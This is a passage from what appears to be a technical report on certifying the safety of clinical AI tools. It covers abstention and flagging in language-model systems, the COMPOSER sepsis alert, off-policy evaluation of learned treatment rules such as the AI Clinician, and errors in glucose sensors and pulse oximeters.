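With a 10% limit on disagreement with the full-size model, the compressed version of Qwen2.5-72B could make every test decision itself. At 5% it referred 1.1% of decisions, and at 1% it referred 45.6%. Five of the eleven models could meet the 1% limit only by referring everything. At the 5% limit, the compressed models disagreed with the full-size ones on an average of 45.3% of referred decisions and 2.9% of the rest, so the referrals were well targeted, but more than half were unnecessary. Unnecessary referrals use some computing time when the fallback is a larger model, but they would be expensive if the fallback were a doctor.

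These figures come from an analysis that used the same calibration data to choose candidate thresholds and to test them, so the formal guarantee doesn't apply to them. Lazem and Teahan also ran a version at the 5% limit that used separate data for the two steps. This raised the estimated running cost by a median of 1 percentage point of the full model's cost, and by at most 8.2 points.

### When one answer is rare

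A limit on the overall error rate can hide a high error rate among rare answers. In the CERTA study, the compressed OpenBioLLM-70B rejected only about 7% of candidates, and a wrong rejection removes correct information from the record. With one threshold for both answers, the model met the 5% target overall, but 17.4% of the rejections it was allowed to make disagreed with the full-size model.

The overall disagreement rate also depends on the mix of acceptances and rejections. Lazem and Teahan kept the thresholds fixed and varied the share of rejections from 5% to 50%. When half of the decisions were rejections, OpenBioLLM's disagreement rate was 9.5%, which implies a rate of about 1.6% among its acceptances. At its usual 7% share of rejections, the same rates for acceptances and rejections average out to 2.7%. At every mix tested, at least one of the eleven models missed the 5% target,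 and the worst model's rate ranged from 5.7% to 9.5%. Different models failed at different mixes. For example, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B exceeded the target when rejections were rare.

Calibrating a separate threshold for each answer solved the problem in this test. No model exceeded 3.9% at any mix. It also increased referrals, partly because rare answers have few calibration cases. OpenBioLLM had 91 rejections in its calibration data, and even with no disagreements among them, the upper bound would have been 7.3%. CERTA therefore referred all of OpenBioLLM's rejections, and the model's answer rate fell from 98.1% to 92.6%. BioMistral-7B had only four rejections, while MMed-Llama-3.1-70B had enough, but too many of them disagreed with the full-size model.

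This protection is limited for a sepsis alert because CERTA groups cases by the model's answer, and the test assumed that the error rate within each group stays the same. If sepsis became twice as common in a hospital, roughly twice as many of the patients labelled "no sepsis" would have it, and a separate threshold for that label would not prevent this. A miss rate calibrated on patients who developed sepsis would be more reliable, as long as the new septic patients were similar to the earlier ones.

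### Flagging sentences instead of withholding documents

When the output is a document, a tool can abstain on part of it. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) checks medical summaries written by a language model. A second model scores every sentence, and CARE flags summary sentences that the source may not support (hallucinations) and source sentences that seem to be important but missing from the summary (omissions).

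Unflagged hallucinations and unflagged omissions have separate limits, both set at 15% in the main experiments. Conformal risk control limits, on average, the share of documents with any unflagged hallucination. Learn Then Test limits, with 95% confidence, the average share of a document's omissions that CARE fails to flag. Omissions require Learn Then Test because CARE has two settings for them, one for how important a sentence must be and one for how likely it is to be missing. The table gives averages over 100 random splits of each dataset.

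| Source documents | Documents with an unflagged hallucination | Summary sentences flagged | Omissions left unflagged | Source sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 12.2% | 13.7% | 5.7% | 29.3% |
| Hospital stays | 12.5% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 62.0% |
| Chest X-ray reports | 5.7% | 24.4% | 2.0% | 26.4% |
| Private discharge records | 12.8% | 22.6% | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Research articles | 6.8% | 7.7% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

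All the error rates are within the limit, but the last column shows how much text was flagged to achieve this. For the private discharge records, CARE flagged 236 of about 359 source sentences per patient. A clinician who has to reread two thirds of the record gains little from a summary. Even then, between 56% and 94% of the long documents had at least one unflagged omission, because the limit applies to the average error rate across documents rather than to each document.

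Flagging sentences was far less wasteful than withholding whole summaries. Bedi and colleagues calibrated two abstention rules to the same hallucination limit, which rejected between 28% and 84% of summaries, including many with no hallucination. CARE's usefulness also depended on the quality of the scoring model. With a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, it met the hallucination limit by flagging every sentence, which satisfies the guarantee but doesn't show a reader which sentences to check.

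More calibration data mainly reduced reading time. For the conversations, CARE flagged 34 source sentences per document after calibrating on 25 documents and 16.5 after calibrating on 75. With fewer than 19 documents, it can't certify any setting at these limits, so it flags the entire source. With the high-probability guarantee, CARE flagged 8% to 151% more source sentences than a search without it.

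In one experiment, the researchers calibrated the importance setting alone and then added the second filter without recalibrating, and the share of unflagged omissions rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%. A hospital could make the same mistake by certifying a sepsis alert and later silencing it for patients already on antibiotics. The certificate applies to the alert before the change, and the new rule can only add misses.

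The limits also depend on who labels the errors. Another language model, GPT-5, labelled the calibration data. On 15 conversations that two clinicians also labelled, the average share of unflagged omissions was 3.3% by GPT-5's labels, 6.7% by one clinician's and 21.0% by the other's. Fifteen conversations are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the choice of labeller could matter more than the choice of statistical method.

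Bedi and colleagues also applied thresholds from one dataset to another without recalibrating, which no guarantee covers. The share of unflagged omissions stayed within 15% in 19 of 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the other, when they applied thresholds from the discharge records to the hospital stays. These results are reassuring mainly because omission rates were so far below the limit on the original data. Hallucination rates were closer to their limit, and when the researchers calibrated on the shorter discharge records and tested on the longer ones, 17.5% of documents had an unflagged hallucination.

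A flag prevents harm only if someone acts on it, and the study of CARE didn't show that its flags improved the finished summaries. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, carried out 75 reviews, which were randomly assigned to show CARE's flags or not. The share of omissions found rose from 50.4% without flags to 79.0% with them, but this counts every omission CARE flagged, whether or not the clinician responded. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be chance (p = 0.08). Reviews took about 11 minutes either way. Only about 18% of the omission flags pointed to a true omission. Clinicians corrected flagged and unflagged hallucinations at similar rates, and according to an automated check, their edits reduced omissions equally with and without the flags.

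### A sepsis alert that rejects unfamiliar cases

COMPOSER, a sepsis alert in use at UC San Diego Health, uses conformal prediction to recognize patients for whom the model should not be relied on. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues describe it in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (2021). The program compares a patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data resemble neither group, perhaps because of a faulty reading or many missing values, COMPOSER marks the case as indeterminate.

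The researchers trained and tested COMPOSER on 515,720 patients from intensive care units and emergency departments in two health systems. Of its more than 6 million predictions, it marked as indeterminate about 20% of those for patients without sepsis and about 8% of those for patients with it. Abstaining more often on patients without sepsis helps reduce false alarms. But an indeterminate result for a septic patient means no warning at that moment, so a hospital that counts only wrong answers would undercount misses.

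The conformal test in COMPOSER limits how often the program labels patients as indeterminate when they are similar to the stored examples. It does not limit missed sepsis, and it can't guarantee that the program will recognize every unfamiliar patient or make correct predictions for familiar ones. A hospital that wants a certified miss rate still has to test the whole alert on its own septic patients, including the indeterminate cases.

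*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) followed 6,217 adults with sepsis in two emergency departments from January 2021 to April 2023. The alert was in use for roughly the last five months. In-hospital deaths were 1.9 percentage points lower (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5) than the study's statistical model predicted without the alert, a relative reduction of 17%. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended early treatments rose by 5.0 points.

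This is better evidence of benefit than a retrospective accuracy score, because it measures what happened to patients after staff began to see the alerts. The increase in early treatment could also plausibly explain the fall in deaths. But the study was not randomized, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. For example, the earlier period included several waves of Covid-19, and a statistical model can adjust only for the changes it includes. The alert may also have affected who counted as a sepsis patient, because researchers often identify suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If alerts led doctors to order more of these, milder cases would enter the count and the death rate would fall even if no one's outcome improved.

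The study evaluated the complete alert along with the staff's response, so it can't show how much the abstentions contributed. To find out, a hospital would have to compare COMPOSER with a version that always gives a prediction, and follow up the patients COMPOSER marked as indeterminate.

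## Judging a new treatment rule from records of old treatment

A developer can test a sepsis alert on old records by running it on each patient and counting the septic patients it misses. This works because the record contains the diagnosis regardless of what the alert would have output. A tool that recommends treatment is harder to test. If it recommends a drug that the patient never received, the record doesn't show what the drug would have done, only the result of the treatment the clinicians chose. Off-policy evaluation means estimating a new treatment rule's results from such records.

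### Reweighting the records

Comparing treated patients with untreated ones can give the wrong answer. In this invented example, clinicians decided which of 200 patients should get a drug.

| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severe patients | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| 100 mild patients | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All 200 | 100 | 25 (25%) | 100 | 16 (16%) |

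The drug lowers the death rate in both groups, yet treated patients died more often overall because most of them were severe.

Importance weights correct for this. A patient's weight is the probability that the new rule chooses the recorded treatment, divided by the probability that clinicians chose it for similar patients. If the new rule gives everyone the drug, each treated severe patient has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, each treated mild patient 1/0.2 = 5, and each untreated patient 0. The weighted number of deaths is 1.25 × 24 + 5 × 1 = 35 out of 200, or 17.5%. The same calculation gives 25% for a rule that never uses the drug, so the drug now correctly appears to help.

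When treatment involves several decisions, the ratios multiply. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic estimator:

estimated outcome = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) / N

w = product, over a patient's decisions, of (new rule's probability of the recorded treatment) / (clinicians' probability of it)

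Here N is the number of patients and R is a patient's outcome. Unequal weights leave less information than the number of records suggests. The effective sample size measures how much is left:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals N if all the weights are the same and approaches 1 if one patient has nearly all the weight. For the rule that gives everyone the drug, it is 64 out of the 200 patients.

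The estimator needs overlap, meaning that clinicians have already given similar patients every treatment the new rule might choose. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, give a formula for the bias when overlap fails. Treatments that nobody tried add nothing to the estimate, so if each violation scores 1, they count as harmless. A rule that always recommends a dose no clinician ever gave would have an estimated violation rate of zero.

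The estimator also assumes that there are no hidden confounders. A confounder affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, as severity does in the example. If the hospital hadn't recorded severity, clinicians would appear to have treated half of all patients at random. Every treated patient would have a weight of 2, and the estimates would return to 25% with the drug and 16% without it. The effective sample size would rise from 64 to 100, so the analysis would look more reliable. With 200,000 patients in the same proportions, the 95% interval around each rate would extend only about 0.3 percentage points either way. A confidence interval measures only chance variation between samples, so it wouldn't account for the bias from leaving out severity, which is the same in every sample.

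Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can show that the records contain every confounder. Clinicians have to judge whether they do from their knowledge of the disease, and for sepsis it is doubtful. In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021) found that their learned rules consistently recommended vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients close to death. Clinicians gave these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. The records didn't show when a family had decided to stop extraordinary measures. Without this information, an algorithm could treat the lack of a vasopressor as the cause of death.

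### Ten decisions in a row

Even with perfect records, a long course of treatment can leave almost no usable data. If a rule recommends one fixed treatment at each of ten decisions, and clinicians chose that treatment half the time, independently at each decision, the probability that a whole record matches the rule is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Out of 19,275 patients, about 19 would match. Each of them would have a weight of 1,024, and everyone else a weight of 0.

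Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds an average using only the range of possible scores, now has to allow for scores from 0 to 1,024. At 95% confidence, its margin is

1,024 × √( ln 20 / (2 × 19,275) ) ≈ 9

A margin of 9 rules out nothing when the outcome must lie between 0 and 1. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 630 million patients. A tighter formula would help, but the evidence would still come from about 19 people. Even if none of 19 equally weighted patients had a violation, the exact upper bound on the violation rate would be 15%.

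The two insulin simulations described earlier avoided this problem. The simulator drew each day's settings at random, so the probability of each choice was known and there were no hidden confounders. Each day also had its own score, so each weight covered one choice of settings instead of a long chain of choices. Sepsis records have neither advantage. Clinicians choose treatments for reasons that may not be in the record, and survival, the outcome that matters most, is known only at the end.

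### The 2018 sepsis study

Gottesman and colleagues tested these methods on records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns which sequence of actions leads to the best result. Every four hours, the learned rule chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor doses. Survival scored +100 and death −100, with a discount for each interval before the outcome.

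The researchers split the patients into training and test sets in 50 ways and applied several estimators to each split. The basic importance-weighted estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. Estimates from a statistical model of how patients respond to treatment were much steadier but far too optimistic. They put the value of the learned rule at about 70, even though a value of 50 already corresponded to no deaths. The clinicians' own treatment, with 21% mortality, had a value of about 30.

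Weighted estimators, which divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, gave plausible values, but the values varied too much to distinguish the learned rule from clinicians' practice, random treatment or no treatment. One estimator ranked "never treat" first. Only patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors matched that rule, and they were less ill to begin with.

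Of the 3,855 patients in a test set, an average of only 25 received treatment that matched the learned rule at every decision. A rule that always made the clinicians' most common choice matched only 167 patients. Patients who matched the learned rule stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients, because longer stays involve more decisions that have to match. The estimates were therefore based mostly on short stays.

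The learned rules also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Clinicians nearly always treated these patients aggressively, and many died anyway. The records contained no very sick patients who went untreated, so the algorithm estimated that this untried option might be better than one with known poor results. A clinician would notice this mistake immediately, but the estimators could not detect it from those records.

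### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known learned rule for sepsis is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They reported, based on a weighted importance-sampling estimate, that it would have improved survival. Jeter, Josef and colleagues questioned this in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). In most of their own runs, a rule of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians' practice. According to *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), Jeter and colleagues were also concerned that the algorithm might recommend dangerous treatments for severely ill patients. The usual treatments for these patients have consistently poor results, while estimates for rare treatments can be high but unreliable.

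The AI Clinician's developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the estimate for the no-drug rule came only from the healthiest patients, but denied that the AI Clinician benefited from the same bias. They argued that a rule exploiting the bias would mostly have recommended no drugs, whereas theirs recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave. They also objected that the critics had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors.

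The reply shows that the AI Clinician is not simply a no-drug rule, but it doesn't establish that the estimated benefit is real. The patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations could still have been unusual in other ways. Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, had found this problem in their own sepsis model.

The reply's other evidence has similar limits. Komorowski and colleagues simulated patients under the clinicians' practice and predicted 22.47% mortality, against an actual 22.5%. This close match doesn't test predictions for treatments that clinicians seldom gave. They also reported that in 513 of the model's 750 patient states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. If the true share is 5%, a single matching decision has a weight of 20, and three in a row have a combined weight of 8,000.

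The original paper also showed that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the AI Clinician's recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own learned rule, but also for rules that chose treatment at random or gave none. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses are small, so almost any rule appears to do well on this measure. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged another flaw in their graph, which counted a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little as a perfect match.

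Both sides agreed that the AI Clinician was not ready for patients. Its developers called it a proof of concept that needed prospective testing, so the dispute was mainly about how much the retrospective estimate could prove.

### Replacing the weights with a model

Many recent studies use fitted Q-evaluation, which fits a model instead of multiplying weights. The model predicts a patient's final outcome from the current state and treatment, assuming that the new rule makes every later decision. For the last decision it learns from the recorded outcome, and for earlier decisions it learns partly from its own predictions for the next step. The average prediction at the start of treatment is the rule's estimated value.

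All the records help to fit the model, so the estimates vary less. But the method still needs overlap and complete records of confounders, and the model has to be flexible enough to represent the true relationship. Where clinicians rarely used a treatment, the model's prediction for it is largely extrapolation. Doubly robust methods use importance weights to correct for the model's errors. If a few patients have nearly all the weight, the correction depends mostly on them.

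Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, used both methods. In their system, a language model proposes combinations of fluid and vasopressor that resemble clinicians' choices, and a second model picks the one with the best predicted outcome. On a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival, the doubly robust estimate for 500 test patients was 0.214 higher than for clinicians' practice, with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300. Without discounting, that difference would mean about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients, though they do not claim a change in mortality.

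The effective sample size was 1.9 patients, and one patient had about two thirds of the total weight. Even a simpler model trained only to imitate clinicians had an effective sample size of 2.46. Its estimated value was −0.48, with an interval from −0.82 to +0.90, compared with about +0.67 for the clinicians. Another rule scored 1.14, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 1. These results make the 0.214 hard to believe, despite its fairly narrow interval. Pei and colleagues calculated that interval by resampling patients while keeping the fitted models fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty in the models. Fitted Q-evaluation also favoured the new rule, but it uses the same fitted models, so it does not independently confirm the result.

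Other studies have similar problems. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, which tested a rule for dosing a sedative, had an effective sample of 3 out of 2,531 patients in one hospital dataset and 8 out of 274 in another, which the paper describes as too small to evaluate the rule with reasonable certainty. *Smart Imitator* reports that its best sepsis rule would cut mortality from 21.4% to 11.87%, plus or minus 0.01 points, with an effective sample of 860. With 860 equally weighted patients, chance alone would give a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the reported 0.01 must measure something else, perhaps variation between training runs.

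### The stroke registry

Rhee (2026) shows in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* how an apparently precise gain can disappear when the outcome is scored differently. Rhee analysed 44,894 stroke patients from a Korean registry, treated after a 2018 change in guidelines. A learned rule chose among six combinations of anti-clotting drugs and statins, both during acute treatment and at discharge. The main outcome was disability three months later, on a scale from 0 to 6.

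Importance weighting failed even with only two decisions. The effective sample size was 93.6 patients, 0.21% of the total, and the largest weight was close to 10^15. Some treatments were rare, and the model of clinicians' choices evidently gave some recorded treatments probabilities near zero. Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation. On a score that combined disability with a penalty for early deterioration, the learned rule appeared to beat physicians by 0.0101 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.014, p = 0.0002).

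Rhee suspected that the score mostly reflected how ill patients were on arrival. Sicker patients received more intensive treatment and had worse outcomes, so the fitted model could wrongly attribute those outcomes to the treatment. To check, Rhee predicted each patient's disability and risk of deterioration from information available before treatment, then scored only the difference between the actual and predicted results. The gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). With disability measured after one year, it fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

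In theory, this adjustment shouldn't change the comparison, because a prediction made before treatment is the same under either rule and subtracting it lowers both rules' values equally. The drop suggests that the fitted model had not properly separated severity from treatment. But the adjusted score also left out an extra penalty for death and a bonus for a very good recovery, and the algorithm presumably learned a new rule from each score. These changes may explain some of the drop. Rhee also estimates that the adjustment could have removed up to 27% of any real benefit, which is too little to explain the whole drop.

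The narrow interval did not reveal the problem because it measured variation across 15 repetitions that all used the same score and the same type of model, and an error they shared would not widen it. Rhee also calculated an E-value, which expresses how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain a result. The value was high, at 18.37, but it does not address severity, which was in the records. Rhee's version also depends on the estimate divided by its standard error, so greater precision alone can raise it.

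Even before the adjustment, the gain was only 0.0101, or about 6% of a point on the disability scale (one point corresponds to 0.167). The study is a preprint by a single author who works for JLK, a medical AI company, and outside researchers need permission to use the patient data. Its numbers need independent confirmation, but hospitals can already apply the same check to other learned rules. If removing baseline severity from the score changes the result, the estimate is not reliable enough to support a certificate.

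### What would make the evidence stronger

The simplest improvement is to evaluate rules that stay close to current practice. In the ten-decision example, if clinicians chose the recommended treatment 90% of the time instead of 50%, about 35% of the records would match the rule. The weight of a matching patient would fall from 1,024 to 2.9, and Hoeffding's margin would fall from 9 to 0.025. Gottesman and colleagues also suggest offering clinicians several reasonable options instead of one, because more of the recorded treatments would match the rule.

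However, a rule close to current practice has less room to improve on it. At a second hospital, Pei and colleagues blended each learned rule with an estimate of clinicians' practice, which limited how far its treatment probabilities could differ from theirs. In the version that used a simpler model instead of a language model, the effective sample was at least 97 patients in each test group of about 190. Picking the treatment with the best predicted outcome now made no clear difference (0.010, interval −0.046 to 0.062). The hospital and treatment options also differed, so the blending may not be the only reason.

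Tang and Wiens propose filling in some of the missing outcomes by asking clinicians what would probably have happened under a treatment the patient didn't receive. Adding these answers as extra patients would distort the mix of cases, so their method splits each patient's weight between the real outcome and the estimated ones. In simulations, this worked better than using the records alone, even when the answers were imperfect. A real certificate, however, would then depend on an assumption about clinicians' judgment instead of one about the data.

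Sensitivity analysis accounts for unrecorded confounders. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the analyst sets a limit on how strongly hidden factors could influence treatment and outcome, then calculates the full range of results compatible with that limit. In the drug example without recorded severity, suppose a hidden factor could multiply or divide a patient's odds of treatment by up to four, as severity did. The estimated death rate if everyone got the drug would then range from about 8% to 57%, instead of a single estimate of 25%. If nobody got it, the range would be about 5% to 43%. The ranges overlap so much that the data can't show which rule is better. For a certificate, the top of the range would have to be below the violation limit, and someone would have to defend the choice of four on medical grounds.

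Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, recommends reporting several estimators together with the effective sample size, but warns that estimators can give similar results because they share wrong assumptions. Some algorithms are designed to avoid treatments that are rare in the data. Zhao points out that this reduces extrapolation but doesn't remove confounding.

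Randomised data solve the confounding problem because chance decides the treatment and the probabilities are known. In a micro-randomised trial, software chooses at random at many separate decision points, which suits low-risk choices with quick results. An insulin calculator could vary its dose slightly within a range the specialist has approved and use the next few hours of glucose readings as the outcome. Each weight would then cover the dose for one meal. If the outcome were survival after sepsis, the weights for a long series of random choices would again have to be multiplied together.

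A conventional randomised trial avoids the chain by assigning each patient to the new rule or to current care for the whole course of treatment. If staff follow the new rule for everyone assigned to it, each of those patients counts once, however many decisions the treatment involves. The developer can then go back to counting violations, and 59 independent patients without a violation are enough to show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 5%. These patients would receive a rule that has no certificate yet, so Zhao recommends starting with silent use, in which staff don't see the recommendations, and then running a limited trial in which clinicians can override them. The violation rate in that trial depends on both the tool and the clinicians' overrides, so it may not hold in a hospital where staff override less often.

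## What the sensors and recorded features leave out

Even a randomised trial counts only the violations that appear in its records. If a patient's glucose falls to 60 mg/dL while her sensor reads 75, the safety test counts the case as safe. A certificate therefore bounds only the rate of recorded violations, and the true rate can be higher.

Records fall short in four main ways. Three are problems of sensor coverage, where a sensor can be inaccurate, a reading can be missing, or readings can be too far apart to catch a short event. The fourth is a problem of feature coverage, which fails when nobody records something that determines the patient's risk.

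### From recorded violations to true ones

If a sensor detects a share s of true violations and never raises a false one, then

recorded rate = s × true rate, so true rate = recorded rate / s

If only 70% of true violations are recorded (s = 0.7), a certified limit of 5% on the recorded rate allows a true rate of up to 7.1%. To certify a true rate of at most 5%, the developer must set the recorded limit at 3.5%, which takes at least 85 cases without a recorded violation instead of 59. False alarms raise the recorded rate, so ignoring them makes the corrected figure too high.

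Usually s is an estimate. Suppose a hospital checks a glucose sensor against blood tests during 100 true lows, and the sensor detects 70 of them. The exact method gives a lower bound of 60% for s at 97.5% confidence. If the 5% bound on recorded violations also holds with 97.5% confidence, the true rate is at most 5%/60%, or 8.3%, with 95% confidence. The confidence drops to 95% because each bound has up to a 2.5% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 5%.

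Missing outcomes need a different correction. If 10% of cases have no recorded outcome, the certificate covers only the other 90%, and in the worst case every missing case is a violation:

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%

More recorded cases can't bring the overall limit below 10%. The developer could assume that the missing cases are not much riskier than the rest, for example that at most 15% of them are violations, which gives an overall limit of 6.0%. Following up some of the missing cases is safer than relying on an assumption. If the hospital traces 59 of them at random and finds no violations, then at most 5% of the missing cases are violations, with 95% confidence. The overall limit is then 5% again, although the total failure probability is now 10%.

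A relative constraint, like the one in the 2017 insulin experiment, is less sensitive to missed events. If the sensor misses the same share of events under the old and new settings, the recorded rates still rank the two correctly. But the sensor may detect a smaller share under the new settings, perhaps because they move episodes of low blood sugar to the night, when it works less well. If that share falls from 90% to 70% while the true rate rises from 5% to 6%, the recorded rate falls from 4.5% to 4.2%, and the new settings wrongly look safer.

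### Glucose sensors that read too low

The share of lows that a glucose monitor detects depends on its accuracy around 70 mg/dL, which an overall accuracy figure hardly reflects. For example, if the average error is 20% for the 4% of readings in the low range and 8% for the rest, the overall average is 8.5%. Deeper lows are also easier to detect. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, a true glucose of 65 has a 31% chance of giving a reading of 70 or more, compared with 7% for a true glucose of 55. A developer therefore needs accuracy figures for each glucose range, measured on lows similar to those the new tool would cause.

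Falsely low readings can injure patients in a way that a test that counts lows doesn't measure, since in the test they only add violations that didn't happen. On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced a correction for about 3 million FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors in the United States because some gave readings below the patient's true glucose. The company traced the fault to one production line and estimated that about half the sensors had already expired or been used.

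The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* warns that people who rely on such readings for a long time may eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin. The agency gave the recall its most serious classification on 4 February 2026. Abbott first announced 736 severe events, 57 of them in the United States, and seven deaths, all in other countries, that were "potentially associated" with the sensors. By 7 January, it had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. These counts don't prove that the fault caused each injury, and we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many people wore faulty sensors.

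When a sensor reads too low, the standard dose formula recommends too little insulin. For a patient with a glucose of 180, a target of 120 and a meal of 60 grams, the dose is 10.8 units with the near-ideal settings. If her sensor reads 120, the calculator recommends 6.0 units, and the records show no violation. If it reads 60, the calculator recommends 1.2 units, and the records show a low that never happened. In both cases, the real harm is that she gets too little insulin and her glucose stays high, which the constraint on low glucose doesn't count.

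Adding a second constraint, on high glucose, would not solve the problem if it used the same sensor, because a sensor that reads too low also misses high glucose. The developer needs a separate measurement, such as fingerstick blood tests or hospital admissions for very high glucose.

A manufacturing fault also affects many patients at once, so their cases are not independent. If every sensor in the approval study came from a sound production line, the study could not have revealed the fault, however many meals it included. According to Abbott's *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION*, the company learned of the problem when users reported wrong low readings. The FDA's advice to use a blood glucose meter when readings don't match symptoms also depends on patients noticing the mismatch. A calculator that receives readings automatically should still show them to the patient and let her enter a different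 value.

### Oximeters and skin tone

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a fingertip. Darker skin absorbs and scatters more of the light, which can make the reading too high. Infobae's *Oxímetro de pulso experimental preciso independientemente del tono de piel, según investigadores* (2026) cites a 2020 *New England Journal of Medicine* study reporting that oximeters may miss dangerously low oxygen in up to 17% of Black patients, three times the rate for white patients. This second-hand figure suggests that the share of low oxygen levels detected differs between groups, but we can't calculate that share without knowing how many low levels the oximeters caught. If an oximeter caught 90% of low levels in lighter-skinned patients and 70% in darker-skinned patients, a recorded rate of 5% in both groups would mean true rates of 5.6% and 7.1%, respectively.

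Dividing by s no longer works if the tool controls the quantity that the sensor measures. For example, a tool might recommend just enough extra oxygen to keep the reading at 90%, under a constraint that counts any level below 88% as a violation. If a patient's oximeter reads 4 points too high, the true level stays at 86%, but the records contain no violation. The detection share from an earlier accuracy study would not apply, because nobody in that study was adjusting the patients' oxygen in response to the faulty readings. The same problem arises when a glucose sensor both sets the insulin dose and records the result.

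The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* lists skin pigmentation, poor circulation, skin thickness, skin temperature, tobacco use and nail polish as possible causes of error. Poor circulation is common in severe sepsis, so the readings may be least reliable for the patients who most need an alert. The first reports of poor performance on darker skin appeared nearly 40 years ago, according to a JAMA article summarised in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*.

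The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is still a draft marked "Not for implementation", and the 2013 guidance applies until the agency finalises the new version. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the draft asks manufacturers to study more participants and classify their skin on the Monk Skin Tone scale. It also proposes combining data from ordinary care with results from laboratory studies that lower participants' oxygen levels under controlled conditions. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the final version is among the agency's second-tier priorities for fiscal 2027, so hospitals can't count on having it soon.

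Some manufacturers report results by skin tone. Philips (2026) states that the accuracy of its new sensor varies by less than 0.5% between lighter and darker skin, with an overall root-mean-square error of 1.6%. These are the company's own figures, and a root-mean-square error doesn't show the direction of the errors. A sensor that always reads 1.6 points too high has the same root-mean-square error as one that reads 1.6 points too high half the time and 1.6 points too low the other half, but the first is more likely to miss low oxygen. A hospital that relies on an oximeter for a safety constraint needs the average signed error for each group of patients and for oxygen levels near its limit.

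Infobae also describes an experimental oximeter from Tufts University, ChromaSense, which measures skin tone and then adjusts its light. In tests, its readings were reportedly within 1.4% to 2.9% of those from standard oximeters. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because the accuracy of standard oximeters is itself in doubt. Comparison with arterial blood samples would be more convincing.

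### Missing readings and long intervals

Continuous glucose monitors can lose contact with the skin during the night, when a sleeping patient is less likely to notice low blood sugar. If this happens on 10% of nights and the safety test excludes them, the worst-case limit across all nights is 14.5%. Filling the gaps with the patient's average reading would be worse, because it would make unknown nights look safe.

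A working sensor can still miss a short event between two readings. If a patient's blood glucose is low for 20 minutes and she tests it once an hour, at a time unrelated to the low, the test detects the low one time in three. A recorded rate of 5% for such lows then means a true rate of 15%. A monitor that records every five minutes would take several readings during the same low.

Sepsis researchers often create long intervals themselves by summarising records in blocks of time, which can hide a short drop in blood pressure. If a patient's average pressure is 75 mmHg for three hours and 50 for the next hour, the four-hour average is about 69, so a test for pressure below 65 misses the drop. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, list 13 earlier studies, 11 of which used four-hour blocks. In their own experiment, they compared blocks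 of one, two, four and eight hours on the same intensive-care patients.

The learned rules chose among 25 dose combinations, as in the 2018 sepsis study, with fluid amounts scaled to the length of the time block. Rules learned from one-hour and two-hour blocks did best overall when the learning algorithm used a fixed model of clinicians' choices. The pattern changed when that model was trained alongside the rule. These results come from weighted records of past treatment, not from patients who received the recommendations, so they show that block length matters but not which length is safest.

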